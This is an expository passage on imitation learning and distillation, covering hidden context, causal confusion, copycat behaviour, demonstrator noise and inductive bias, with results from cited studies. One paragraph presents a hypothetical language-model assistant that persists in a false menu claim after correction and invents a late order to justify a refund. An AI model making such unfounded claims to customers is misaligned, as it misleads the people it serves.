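Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, estimated the upper limit on how closely a student can copy a teacher whose extra information they controlled. The task is to decide which piece of information to pay for next, such as which medical test to order for a patient. The teacher is a fixed procedure that uses the correct diagnosis and the results of tests nobody has ordered yet. For each possible test, it calculates the error a separate prediction model would make given the result, and it chooses the test with the smallest error. The student must imitate these choices using only the results already on file.

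The researchers estimated the best possible agreement by grouping each patient with the patients whose visible results were most similar, then measuring how often the teacher made the group's most common choice. If the teacher makes different choices for patients with similar visible results, those results don't determine its choice. The recoverable share ranged from 0.30 to 0.53 across six datasets. The table gives the figures for the start, when the student has only the free information, such as age and sex in the medical data.

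| Dataset | Recoverable share | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cube (synthetic) | 0.297 | 0.091 |
| Adult (census records) | 0.385 | 0.083 |
| Heart disease | 0.418 | 0.091 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 0.428 | 0.091 |
| PhysioNet (intensive care) | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 0.513 | 0.167 |

These estimates are rough. Patients in a group aren't identical, so a student might tell apart some cases that the method lumps together. Small groups also tend to make the most common choice look more dominant than it is. As a check, Meng and colleagues compared the outcomes in each group with the prediction model's output. At the starting point, the correlation was 0.935 for MiniBooNE but only 0.104 for Cube, so the lowest figure in the table is also the least reliable.

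They then looked for other reasons why students fell short of the teacher. Wider networks and two more elaborate designs changed the accuracy of the final predictions by at most about one percentage point on average. Changing the prediction model or the costs of the tests made little difference to how the method ranked against others. Finally, they trained a student on the test patients' own labels, which ought to remove any difficulty generalising to new patients. On the heart data, accuracy was 84.9% with the teacher's choices, 63.6% with the ordinary student's and 70.1% with this student's. Across the datasets, this student closed only 16% to 54% of the gap between the ordinary student and the teacher.

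Meng and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is mainly due to missing information. The last experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a student could have closed the gap with no new information by memorising every test patient. Its failure to do so could mean that it fitted its data poorly. The conclusion rests more on the low estimated ceilings combined with every other design's failure to do much better.

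A student can perform well even if it can't match the teacher's choices very often. On the glioma data, the student achieved 90% of the available gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of ordering every test. Presumably several tests are often about equally useful, so the student loses little by choosing a different test than the teacher did.

### Cues that the cameras missed

In robotics, a human operator often sees more than the robot's cameras record. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) gives the example of an operator who checks the gripper from the side before closing it. The recording contains only a blocked view from the front, so in the data the gripper closes for no visible reason.

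The team tested this with a block placed outside the robot's initial view, which the robot had to pick up with the nearer hand. They collected demonstrations in three ways and trained the same kind of model on each set:

| How the operator chose the hand | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Had only the robot's view, but knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
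| Had the robot lean over and look first | 100% | 60% |

The averaging formula predicts the first two results. If the block is equally likely to be on either side and nothing in the image indicates which, the best possible agreement is 50%. Giving the operator the same view as the robot in the second condition wasn't enough, because the operator still knew where the block was and chose based on that. Only the third set of demonstrations showed the reason for the choice before the choice itself.

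Each figure comes from 30 trials on one task with one type of model. The 47-point difference in choosing the hand is still far too large to be chance. The improvement in picking up the block is harder to interpret, because leaning over may also have given the robot a better view for the grasp.

### When an extra input misleads the student

Despite these results, giving a student an extra input can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with two imaginary student drivers. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered.

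In the recordings, braking lasts for many frames. The light is already on in nearly all of them because the driver was braking a moment earlier, so "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's next action very well. The first student learns that rule, and its training loss is low. On the road, the light comes on only if the student brakes, and the student brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking. The second student has to base its decision on the pedestrian in front of the car.

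De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion. What happened at the previous moment affects both what the student sees now and what the driver does now, so the light and the braking are correlated even though the light doesn't cause the braking. The student learns $P(a \mid x)$, the driver's action when $x$ happens to occur, but it needs $P(a \mid do(x))$, the driver's action when someone sets $x$ from outside, for example by switching on the light by hand.

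The size student and the urgency student would keep agreeing with the clerk until the post changed, but a driver's actions affect what the driver sees next, so the student's own driving breaks the pattern. *CIVIL* (2025) presents a method for a related problem, in which the pattern comes from the demonstrations instead. It describes a robot that learns to find a cup from the position of a bowl, because the bowl was always next to the cup during training.

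To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the teacher's previous action to the student's input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small symbol in the picture. Students with this input either needed many more demonstrations to match students without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the student with the extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

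They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A student that saw the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 versus 0.989 (lower is better). When the students drove, the one with the history went about half as far as the other and averaged 6.49 collisions versus 3.38, although the counts varied widely. A developer who measured fidelity only on recorded driving would therefore have chosen the student that drove worse.

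### Students that repeat themselves

A few frames of video can reveal the driver's previous action, just as the brake light does. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The recorded driver brakes for many steps, then accelerates for many steps. A student that repeats the previous action gets every step right except the one at which the driver sets off, but if it drove the car itself, it would keep braking and never leave the light.

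Wen and colleagues expect a student to repeat the previous action when the teacher's actions change slowly and the student can work out the previous action from its input. They trained students on six simulated robots, giving them the joint positions at the last two moments but not the speeds. They measured how well a separate network could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The students' actions were more predictable than the teacher's on all six robots. On a one-legged hopping robot, for example, the squared error of the predictions was 0.0086 for the teacher and 0.0011 for the student. Students with more predictable actions also tended to earn lower rewards. Some students controlling a running robot never moved from their starting position.

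Even so, adding a second frame improved the reward on five of the six robots, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. The problem is that the two frames together also show the previous action.

Wen and colleagues tried to remove harmful information about the previous action from the student's internal summary of the frames. They trained a second network to recover the previous action from the summary, and trained the student to make that harder. The second network also received the correct next action, so training did not push the student to discard information it needed to predict that action. The full method also trained the student to keep its summary as brief as possible. Rewards rose from 592 to 1,296 on a walking robot, where the teacher scored 2,428, and from 293 to 1,086 on the hopping robot, where the teacher scored 1,780.

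On the hopping robot, a student trained without the pressure for brevity scored 683, more than twice the ordinary student's score, even though its squared error in predicting the teacher's recorded actions was about ten times as large. The method requires the developer to know in advance that the previous action is the problem, and it brought no significant improvement when the input was images.

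### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces similar repetition to information the student cannot see. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows which box contains the prize and always opens that box. The student learns from records that show only which box the teacher opened and what was inside.

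The student works perfectly as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the teacher opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize, since the teacher would not have opened that box otherwise. When the student chooses for itself, it picks a box at random, so the true chance of a prize is one half. But it still predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own guess as if it came from someone who knew where the prize was.

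The correct calculation treats the student's action as set from outside. If $\theta$ is the position of the prize, then $P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$. Opening a box at random is therefore no evidence of where the prize was, and the student should learn only from what it finds inside.

The error grows over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues model a gambling machine with five levers. The teacher knows the best lever and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the student pulls a lever and gets nothing. Failure is three times as likely on a bad lever as on the best one, so the student should divide the odds that this lever, rather than any given other lever, is the best by three. But if the student treats its own pull as the teacher's choice, it first multiplies those odds by six, because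 the teacher is six times as likely to pull the best lever as any given other one. The net effect is to double the odds, so the student becomes more confident that a lever is the best each time it pulls that lever and gets nothing.

In one of three sample runs, such a student pulled the same wrong lever in 19 of 20 rounds, although that lever paid out only five times. In another run the student also settled on a wrong lever, and in the third it found the right one. When the researchers treated the student's pulls as interventions, the student was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

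A language model faces the same problem because its own sentences become part of the text it continues. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that keeps telling a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu, even after the customer corrects it. Once the model has made the claim, it continues as though the claim came from someone who had read the menu. A student might likewise learn from replies that a teacher wrote with each customer's file open. Because those replies often mention late orders, the student could tell a customer that their last order arrived late without having seen the file. It could then apologise and offer a refund as if the file had confirmed the delay.

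The effect is small when the text the student sees already reveals the information the teacher used, such as when the customer's message mentions the late order.

### Remedies and their conditions

The most direct remedy for hidden context is to record the missing variable. With the urgent mark restored, the clerk's student could reach 100%. But the student also needs the variable once deployed, which rules out information such as a patient's eventual diagnosis. The developer also has to know which variables the teacher uses and avoid adding ones that result from the teacher's actions. When the variable can't be recorded, developers can limit the teacher to the student's information, or have the teacher look for the missing information on camera, as the robot operators did.

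A longer history can substitute for the missing variable if the hidden context stays the same for a while and affects what the student observes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied tasks in which the context is fixed at the start of each episode. The student can't match the teacher at first, but it may work out the context during the episode. They prove that it can eventually perform about as well as the teacher if its observations are enough to identify the context and its early mistakes do no lasting harm. History doesn't help when the context keeps changing and each change affects only one step.

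The proof applies to students that train on the results of their own actions. Swamy and colleagues found that students trained only on recorded demonstrations could fail even with the full history. In a game like the one with the levers, they varied how often the teacher made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. Students trained on their own actions succeeded whenever the feedback carried any information. Students trained only on demonstrations succeeded in some settings, but in the rest they chose a lever at random and were still pulling it after 2,000 rounds. A small change in either error rate could determine whether they succeeded. These results fit the arithmetic above, in which the student escapes only if the evidence from failures outweighs the false evidence from its own pulls. The arithmetic also fits their finding that a more error-prone teacher was safer to copy, because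 each pull then appears to be weaker evidence of which lever is best.

A student can get the training it needs by acting and then asking what the teacher would have done. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. They designed it to teach students what to do in situations the teacher never gets into. Ortega and colleagues argue that hidden context also makes queries necessary, because without queries the student's error remains however large the model or the dataset. The teacher must know the hidden context when it answers. On Wen and colleagues' walking robot, DAgger reached a reward of 2,170 with 1,000 queries, far above their own method, but only 701 with 100. Querying also can't improve the student's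 first choice between two closed boxes, which will be right half the time however often the teacher corrects it.

Researchers disagree about whether recorded demonstrations can ever be enough. Ortega and colleagues note that if the student's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Even if the data contain every possible sequence, a recording that begins with the student's action may come from a case with a different hidden context. Swamy and colleagues likewise argue that it is hard to guarantee that an offline method such as Wen and colleagues' will work. That method does improve results in simulation, but the gains depend on an assumption about which information is harmful, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

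Interventions can test such assumptions. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then search for the subset the teacher uses. They either ask the teacher what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or run the network with different subsets and compare the rewards. On two simple control tasks, comparing rewards identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Asking the teacher requires one who can answer, and this method failed on the Atari games. Comparing rewards requires a measure of success and a setting where failures do no harm. Both methods work best when each input represents one quantity. Performance fell when the researchers scrambled the inputs of one task so that every number mixed several quantities.

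Some methods need less from the teacher. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a way to find and mask misleading inputs by varying the starting state, without querying the teacher or measuring rewards. Its experiments cover only two simple simulated tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the student towards the relevant parts of an image using recordings of where human demonstrators looked. Neither method can recover a cue that the student cannot see.

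A developer may therefore want to know in advance whether imitation is possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for deciding this when the teacher and student observe different things, such as when a driver hears car horns but the dataset contains only images. The algorithm works from a diagram of what affects what, so it can account for the horns only if someone already knows that they matter.

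## Teachers that act differently in the same situation

Recording a missing variable makes a teacher predictable only if that variable caused the apparent randomness. Some teachers would answer identical requests differently even if the student had all the teacher's inputs.

A clerk may deliberately approve 30% of large requests at random so that customers can't learn how to get theirs approved. A tired clerk may intend to refuse every large request but tick the wrong box on 30% of them. Or the records may come from an office of ten clerks, seven of whom refuse every large request while three approve them all.

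If the records leave out the clerks' names, they look the same for all three offices, with 70% of large requests refused in no visible pattern. But the rules to copy are different. The lottery clerk's rule is to refuse 70% of large requests at random. The tired clerk's rule is to refuse them all, and the approvals are mistakes. In the office of ten, each clerk follows a fixed rule, and the 70/30 split reflects only which clerk handled each request.

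Sending the forms back to the same clerks for a second decision, as in the earlier test, would pick out the ten clerks, because each would repeat every answer. A mixture of teachers is a form of hidden context, so adding the clerks' names to the student's input would make their decisions fully predictable. A lottery is harder to tell from a run of mistakes, because the difference depends on what the clerk was trying to do, which can't be determined from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued.

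### Copying the odds or the likeliest answer

Suppose one student refuses large requests at random 70% of the time, and another always refuses them. As with the cropped forms, the student that refuses at random matches the lottery clerk's next decision 58% of the time, and the one that always refuses matches it 70% of the time. If the clerk decided the same request twice, the two decisions would also match only 58% of the time, which is less often than the student that always refuses matches the clerk.

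| Measure, for large requests | Copies the odds | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Same likeliest answer as the clerk (top-1 agreement) | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with a fresh decision | 58% | 70% |
| KL divergence from the clerk | 0 | Infinite |
| Approvals per 1,000 (clerk: 300) | 300 | 0 |

These figures apply to the transfer set, to next month's post and to a different mix of requests, because both students consider only size, which is also the feature the clerk relies on. But the clerk's chance of refusing rises from 0% to 70% when a request is large, and only the student that copies the odds matches that increase.

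For the lottery clerk, copying the odds is more faithful, because always refusing makes every answer predictable and defeats the purpose of the lottery. For the tired clerk, always refusing is closer to the intended rule. For the office of ten, copying the odds preserves the overall approval rate but matches none of the clerks, while always refusing matches seven of them.

With a language model, the developer can make this choice after training. A student that has learned the 70/30 split reproduces it when it samples at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, it always gives the more likely answer.

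### Guarantees for deterministic and random teachers

Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee about copying the odds that covers deterministic and random teachers alike. It concerns whole episodes, meaning complete sequences of situations and actions. If the teacher produces episode $o$ with probability $P(o)$ and the student with probability $Q(o)$, the squared Hellinger distance between them is

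$$D^2_H(P,Q) = \sum_o \Big(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\Big)^2.$$

It ranges from 0, when all the probabilities match, to 2, when the student and the teacher never produce the same episode. After training on $n$ recorded episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2_H \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of rules the student considers. The guarantee assumes that this set is finite and contains the teacher's rule, that the episodes are independent, and that training finds the rule with the lowest logarithmic loss.

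In the clerk's office, each request is an episode with one step. Suppose the student is limited to rules that refuse each of the sixteen kinds of request with a probability that is a multiple of 10%. There are 11¹⁶ such rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 38.4. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the bound is 2 × (38.4 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 0.083. If large requests make up a fifth of all requests, a student that always refuses them but is otherwise perfect is at a distance of 0.065 from the lottery clerk. The bound can't exclude this student until there are about 1,270 records. In practice, training would exclude it at the first approved large request, because the student gives approval of such requests a probability of zero.

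The same distance can allow a much larger error in the probabilities when the teacher is random than when it is deterministic. A student that refuses 60% of large requests when the clerk refuses 70% has a distance of 0.011 on those requests. If the clerk always refuses, a student at that distance can approve only 1.1% of them. An error of size $e$ in the probabilities adds roughly $e$ to the distance when the teacher is deterministic, but about $e^2$ when the teacher's answers are well mixed. Since the bound on the distance shrinks like $1/n$, the error shrinks like $1/n$ for a deterministic teacher and like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a random one.

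Foster and colleagues show a similar difference in how well the student performs. Let $J$ be the expected total reward in an episode, $R$ the largest possible total, $\pi^*$ the teacher's rule and $\hat\pi$ the student's. For a deterministic teacher,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a random teacher, the main term of the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, where

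$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}\big[(V(x_h) - Q(x_h,a_h))^2\big].$$

$V(x_h)$ is the teacher's expected reward from step $h$ onwards before it chooses an action, and $Q(x_h,a_h)$ is its expected reward after it chooses $a_h$. The quantity $\sigma^2$ therefore measures how much the teacher's random choices affect the outcome. In the earlier profit example, approving a large order that isn't urgent loses £50 on average, and refusing it earns nothing. A clerk who approves 30% of these orders at random loses an average of £15 per order, which gives a $\sigma$ of about £23. If the clerk always refused and chose randomly between two equally good wordings, $\sigma$ would be zero and the student would regain the faster rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

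The slower rate is unavoidable in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with three situations, two actions and two candidate rules in which any student has at least a one in eight chance of falling short of the teacher by an amount proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. This holds even if the student can question the teacher during training. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) also derives a better bound for deterministic teachers in finite problems, because a variance term in its analysis vanishes.

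None of these guarantees depends directly on whether the teacher's rule is sensitive to context. The rate is faster if the rule is deterministic and slower if it chooses at random. Context matters only because it increases the number of rules the student has to consider.

An earlier result seems to contradict this difference in rates. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the student learns what to do in each of $S$ possible situations separately, over episodes of $H$ steps. In situations it has seen, it picks each action as often as the teacher did in the recordings, and in the others it acts at random. With $N$ recorded episodes, its expected shortfall is at most about $SH^2/N$ for a deterministic teacher and $SH^2\log(N)/N$ for a random one, so the two bounds differ only by a factor of $\log(N)$.

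This is because Rajaraman and colleagues average over all the datasets the student might have received. From 100 decisions on large requests, one student might learn to refuse 65% and another 75%. The average over all such students is exactly 70%, so their gains and losses cancel out, and the only shortfall left comes from situations missing from the records. But a developer usually trains on one dataset, and with 100 records the student's refusal rate will typically be off by about √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. Foster and colleagues think the faster average rate is specific to problems with few situations and is unlikely to hold more generally. Rajaraman and colleagues also note that matching a random teacher's probabilities is slow even when there is only one situation.

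### Noise in robot demonstrations

In robotics, an inconsistent teacher can cause more trouble because each action affects what the robot sees next. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, argue that good demonstrations keep the student in situations like those it trained on. They prove that

$$D_{KL}(\rho_A,\rho_E) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_A^t}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_A(\cdot\mid s),\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

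where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_E$ describe how often the student and the teacher get into each situation, $\rho_A^t$ is the student's distribution at step $t$, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_E$ are their rules. A mismatch at the first step counts $H$ times as much as one at the last. A robot may have only a few recorded actions for any given situation, so if those actions vary a lot, the student will struggle to match them. The researchers therefore recommend that demonstrators act as consistently as possible.

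The teachers in this experiment were programs the researchers wrote to perform two simulated tasks. The researchers added random noise in one of two ways. Policy noise changed the teacher's actions, so the student trained on the altered actions. System noise disturbed the movement that followed each action, so the student trained on the teacher's correct responses to unexpected positions. The researchers matched the noise levels so that the robot reached equally varied positions with both methods.

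In the first task, a point had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The table gives the students' success rates in tests with little system noise.

| Noise level in the demonstrations | System noise, 1,000 demonstrations | Policy noise, 1,000 | System noise, 10 | Policy noise, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 78.0% |
| 0.02 | 98.7% | 87.7% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 0.03 | 98.3% | 97.0% | 99.7% | 88.7% |
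| 0.04 | 100.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 88.3% |

Students of the consistent teacher did better in every comparison, and the gap was usually larger when they had only ten demonstrations. The second task was to fit a square nut over a peg. At a matched noise level, with 200 demonstrations, students succeeded 82.0% of the time after training with system noise and 73.0% with policy noise. With 50 demonstrations, the rates were 69.7% and 49.3%. The amount of data probably matters because the noise averages to zero over many examples but not over a few.

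However, the same experiments show that adding noise to the teacher's actions can help the student. With 50 demonstrations of the nut task, raising the policy noise from 0.005 to 0.01 increased success from 32.7% to 61.3%. Noise pushes the arm off its usual path and the teacher then brings it back, so the student sees examples of recovery that a flawless teacher's demonstrations lack. A consistent teacher is therefore better when both datasets cover equally varied positions, but an inconsistent teacher may be better if the consistent teacher's demonstrations are all alike.

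System noise provides the variety without corrupting the recorded actions. It can also make up for inconsistent actions. In the obstacle task, with ten demonstrations and the highest level of policy noise, adding system noise raised success from 88.3% to 100%. But too much system noise lowers success. With 200 demonstrations of the nut task and little noise in the test, success fell from 69.7% at a system noise of 0.1 to 31.3% at 0.4, probably because the demonstrations were spread too thinly. Belkhale and colleagues also cite Michael Laskey and colleagues, who injected noise into the controls during data collection and got benefits similar to those of DAgger.

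### One demonstrator or several

Human teachers vary in more complicated ways than random noise does. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people control simulated robot arms remotely. For each task, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill gave 50 each. The researchers trained one type of student that saw only the current situation and another that also remembered earlier ones.

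| Task | No memory, one operator | No memory, six operators | Memory, one operator | Memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a can | 95.3% | 86.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut | 78.7% | 52.7% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3% | 11.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% |

Students did worse with six operators, even with 50% more demonstrations, except where success was already 100%. On the nut task, memory cut the difference from 26 percentage points to 6. Memory may help the student work out which operator's method it is partway through carrying out. The operator doesn't change during a demonstration, so this resembles the fixed hidden contexts in which Swamy and colleagues found that history can help.

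The six operators also differed in skill, so their inconsistency may not explain the lower scores. Mandlekar and colleagues divided them into the two best, two adequate and two worst. On the nut task, adding 100 demonstrations from the worst pair to the best pair's 100 lowered the success rate of a student without memory from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of a student with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. The effect of mixing teachers therefore depends on the student as well as on the data.

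Belkhale and colleagues tried to measure consistency in the same recordings by grouping similar situations and calculating how much the operators' actions varied within each group. On the nut task, the variance was almost the same for the best pair of operators (0.062) and the worst (0.061), but students trained on the best pair's demonstrations succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 2% for the worst pair's. The researchers suspect that the measure misses habits such as grasping the nut in different places, because it compares actions only one moment at a time. Demonstration length was a better guide to success, averaging 190 steps for the best pair and 350 for the worst.

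*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) presents a more recent measure that ranks demonstrations without training a student. It splits the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast components and adds up their power. Higher totals are supposed to indicate jerky, hesitant movement. The researchers tested the measure on the can and nut recordings, scoring each operator's skill from 1 to 3. After they discarded the worst-ranked half of the demonstrations, the rest had an average skill score of 2.53 for the can task and 2.47 for the nut task. Random selection gives 1.99, and a perfect ranking would give 2.67. Two competing methods scored between 2.30 and 2.37.

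The measure may work for a different reason than the one Sojib and colleagues give. Total power across all frequencies depends only on which positions the hand occupies and for how many time steps, so shuffling a smooth path into a random order wouldn't change its score under the formula as written. Longer demonstrations tend to score worse, and less skilled operators take longer, which may explain much of the measure's success. The measure is also computed separately for each demonstration, so it can't show whether two demonstrators contradict each other.

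### Students that outperform their teachers

If teachers make different mistakes, a student can combine their answers and do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transcendence* using chess, where a player's skill is easy to measure. They first show in theory that matching the teachers' probabilities isn't enough. If several teachers contribute equally to the data, a student that copies it perfectly learns the average of their rules, as with any hidden context. The student's expected reward is then the average of the teachers' rewards, which can't be higher than the best teacher's.

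A student that always gives the most likely answer can outperform its best teacher. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from six poor moves, so that each poor move has a 10% chance. A student that copies these odds also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most likely move finds it every time. Lowering the temperature makes the student favor the most likely move, so it works like a majority vote, although the top move doesn't need more than half the votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student can outperform a single teacher that makes random mistakes, as well as a group of teachers that each excel at different kinds of input and guess on the rest.

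The researchers tested this by training models with 50 million parameters on games from lichess.org, a public chess site. The training data for each model contained only the moves and results of games between players below a maximum rating, without the rules or board positions. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against a standard chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

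The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its less diverse data. They found that lowering the temperature helped mostly by greatly improving play in a few positions. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes.

A vote can't correct mistakes that most teachers share. If six of ten clerks misread the same instruction, a student that matches how often the clerks give each answer will make their mistake 60% of the time, but a student that always gives the most common answer will make it every time. For the same reason, sampling at a low temperature can remove a teacher's rare but deliberate choices along with its mistakes.

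### When averaging produces an answer nobody gave

A vote always selects an answer that at least one teacher gave, but averaging numbers may not. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees to the left of an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees to the right. A student that predicts a single angle $a$ and minimises the squared error has an average loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-30)^2 = a^2 + 900.$$

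The loss is lowest at $a = 0$, so the student drives straight into the obstacle. More demonstrations of the same kind only make it output that angle more reliably. The demonstrators may all be perfectly consistent and equally skilled, so filtering them by quality wouldn't help.

A student that can represent both angles as separate possibilities can choose one, but it also has to stick to that choice. If it chooses again at every step, its left and right turns may cancel out and leave it heading for the obstacle. It could avoid this by remembering its earlier steps or by choosing a whole sequence of actions at once. Developers could also ask the demonstrators to agree on which side to pass.

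Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, distinguish between demonstrators who differ in skill and those who are equally good but act differently. Their method estimates each demonstrator's skill without labels showing who the experts are. It assumes that all demonstrators intend to follow the same best rule, and that less skilled ones carry it out with more noise. That assumption fits tired clerks better than drivers who prefer different sides of an obstacle. Other methods learn a separate pattern of behaviour for each demonstrator, which would keep the drivers' two routes separate. But Tangkaratt and colleagues point out that the developer then has to know which demonstrators are skilled in order to choose a pattern.

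## What the student assumes where the outputs say nothing

Tangkaratt and colleagues chose and stated their assumption about demonstrators. Every student also has assumptions that nobody chose or wrote down, and these determine its answers in cases the records don't settle.

For example, the clerk's misleading records, in which every small request was urgent and no large one was, left four rules based on at most two features:

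| Rule | Small, not urgent | Large, urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse large requests | Approve | Refuse |
| Refuse requests that are not urgent | Refuse | Approve |
| Refuse only large requests that are not urgent | Approve | Approve |
| Approve only small urgent requests | Refuse | Refuse |

The four rules cover every possible pair of answers to the unseen requests, so the records don't determine either answer. The student's inductive bias determines which rule it learns, by ranking those that fit the records equally well. A student that ranks one-feature rules highest will miss the clerk's exception rule, as the size student and the urgency student did, while one that ranks rules with few refusals highest will learn it immediately.

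Bayes' rule expresses the ranking in numbers. If $P(h)$ is the weight a student gives to rule $h$ before seeing any records, its weight after seeing records $D$ is

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

When two rules make the records equally likely, the ratio of their weights does not change. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) suggests treating a rule's starting weight, called the prior, as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting the rule. A student can still learn a rule with a low prior, but only from records that clearly favour it.

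### Where the ranking comes from

Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as a summary of everything that makes a rule easier or harder to learn. For a neural network, which doesn't contain a list of weighted rules, this includes its architecture, training procedure, pretraining and capacity.

The architecture makes some rules easier to compute than others. The training procedure adjusts the parameters in small steps, so the student learns some patterns before others, and training may end before it learns the rest. Pretraining gives the student parameters that already reflect other data, and sometimes these are the same parameters its teacher started from. A student pretrained on millions of business letters may predict that offices make exceptions for urgent orders, while one trained only on four columns of yes and no has no basis for that prediction. A small network also can't represent some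 rules at all, as with the jet-sorting student, which had only 1,237 parameters.

Researchers can separate these sources by changing one and keeping the others fixed. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) varied the data and the type of learner, testing 530 people and several kinds of network. Participants saw a picture inside a ring of seven other pictures and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. During training, one picture in the ring matched the central one, and the right digit was always three steps clockwise from it. Participants could learn this rule or memorise the digit that went with each picture. Nobody told them the rule, but they found out after each trial whether they were right.

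The tests separated the two strategies, because only the rule worked with unfamiliar pictures and only memory worked when a familiar picture was in the centre with no match in the ring. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Pictures in training | Rule test, people | Memory test, people |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| A few very common | 17.0% | 97.4% |

Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, showed the same pattern more strongly. People's accuracy by the end of training did not depend on the mix of pictures, so nobody could have told from their training scores which strategy they had learned. Varied examples favour the rule, presumably because they give the learner more separate answers to memorise while the rule stays the same.

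Feed-forward networks and LSTMs also learned the training task, but neither learned the rule, whatever the mix. They had the same data as the transformers, so the architecture must have made the difference. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield note that both types can learn such rules under other conditions.

When half the training trials were varied and half repetitive, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned both strategies. People who saw the varied trials first did better on the rule test than those who saw them last, and no worse on the memory test. The transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first.

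These were tiny transformers trained from scratch on an artificial task, so the percentages won't carry over to a language model. But the experiment suggests that a developer who distils a teacher by repeatedly collecting its answers to the same few requests may get a student that has only memorised those answers.

### Rules that are sensitive to many features

Why might an architecture favour some rules over others? For transformers, the best-studied answer concerns how easily a rule's output changes. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no rule $f$ at an input $x$ is the number of features that would change the output if they alone were flipped. With $n$ features, and $x^{\oplus i}$ for the input with feature $i$ flipped,

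$$s(x,f) = \#\{\,i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \ne f(x)\,\}, \qquad \text{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x s(x,f).$$

The second quantity is the average sensitivity over all inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) draws an analogy between sensitivity and the smoothness of a continuous curve. The output of a highly sensitive rule changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

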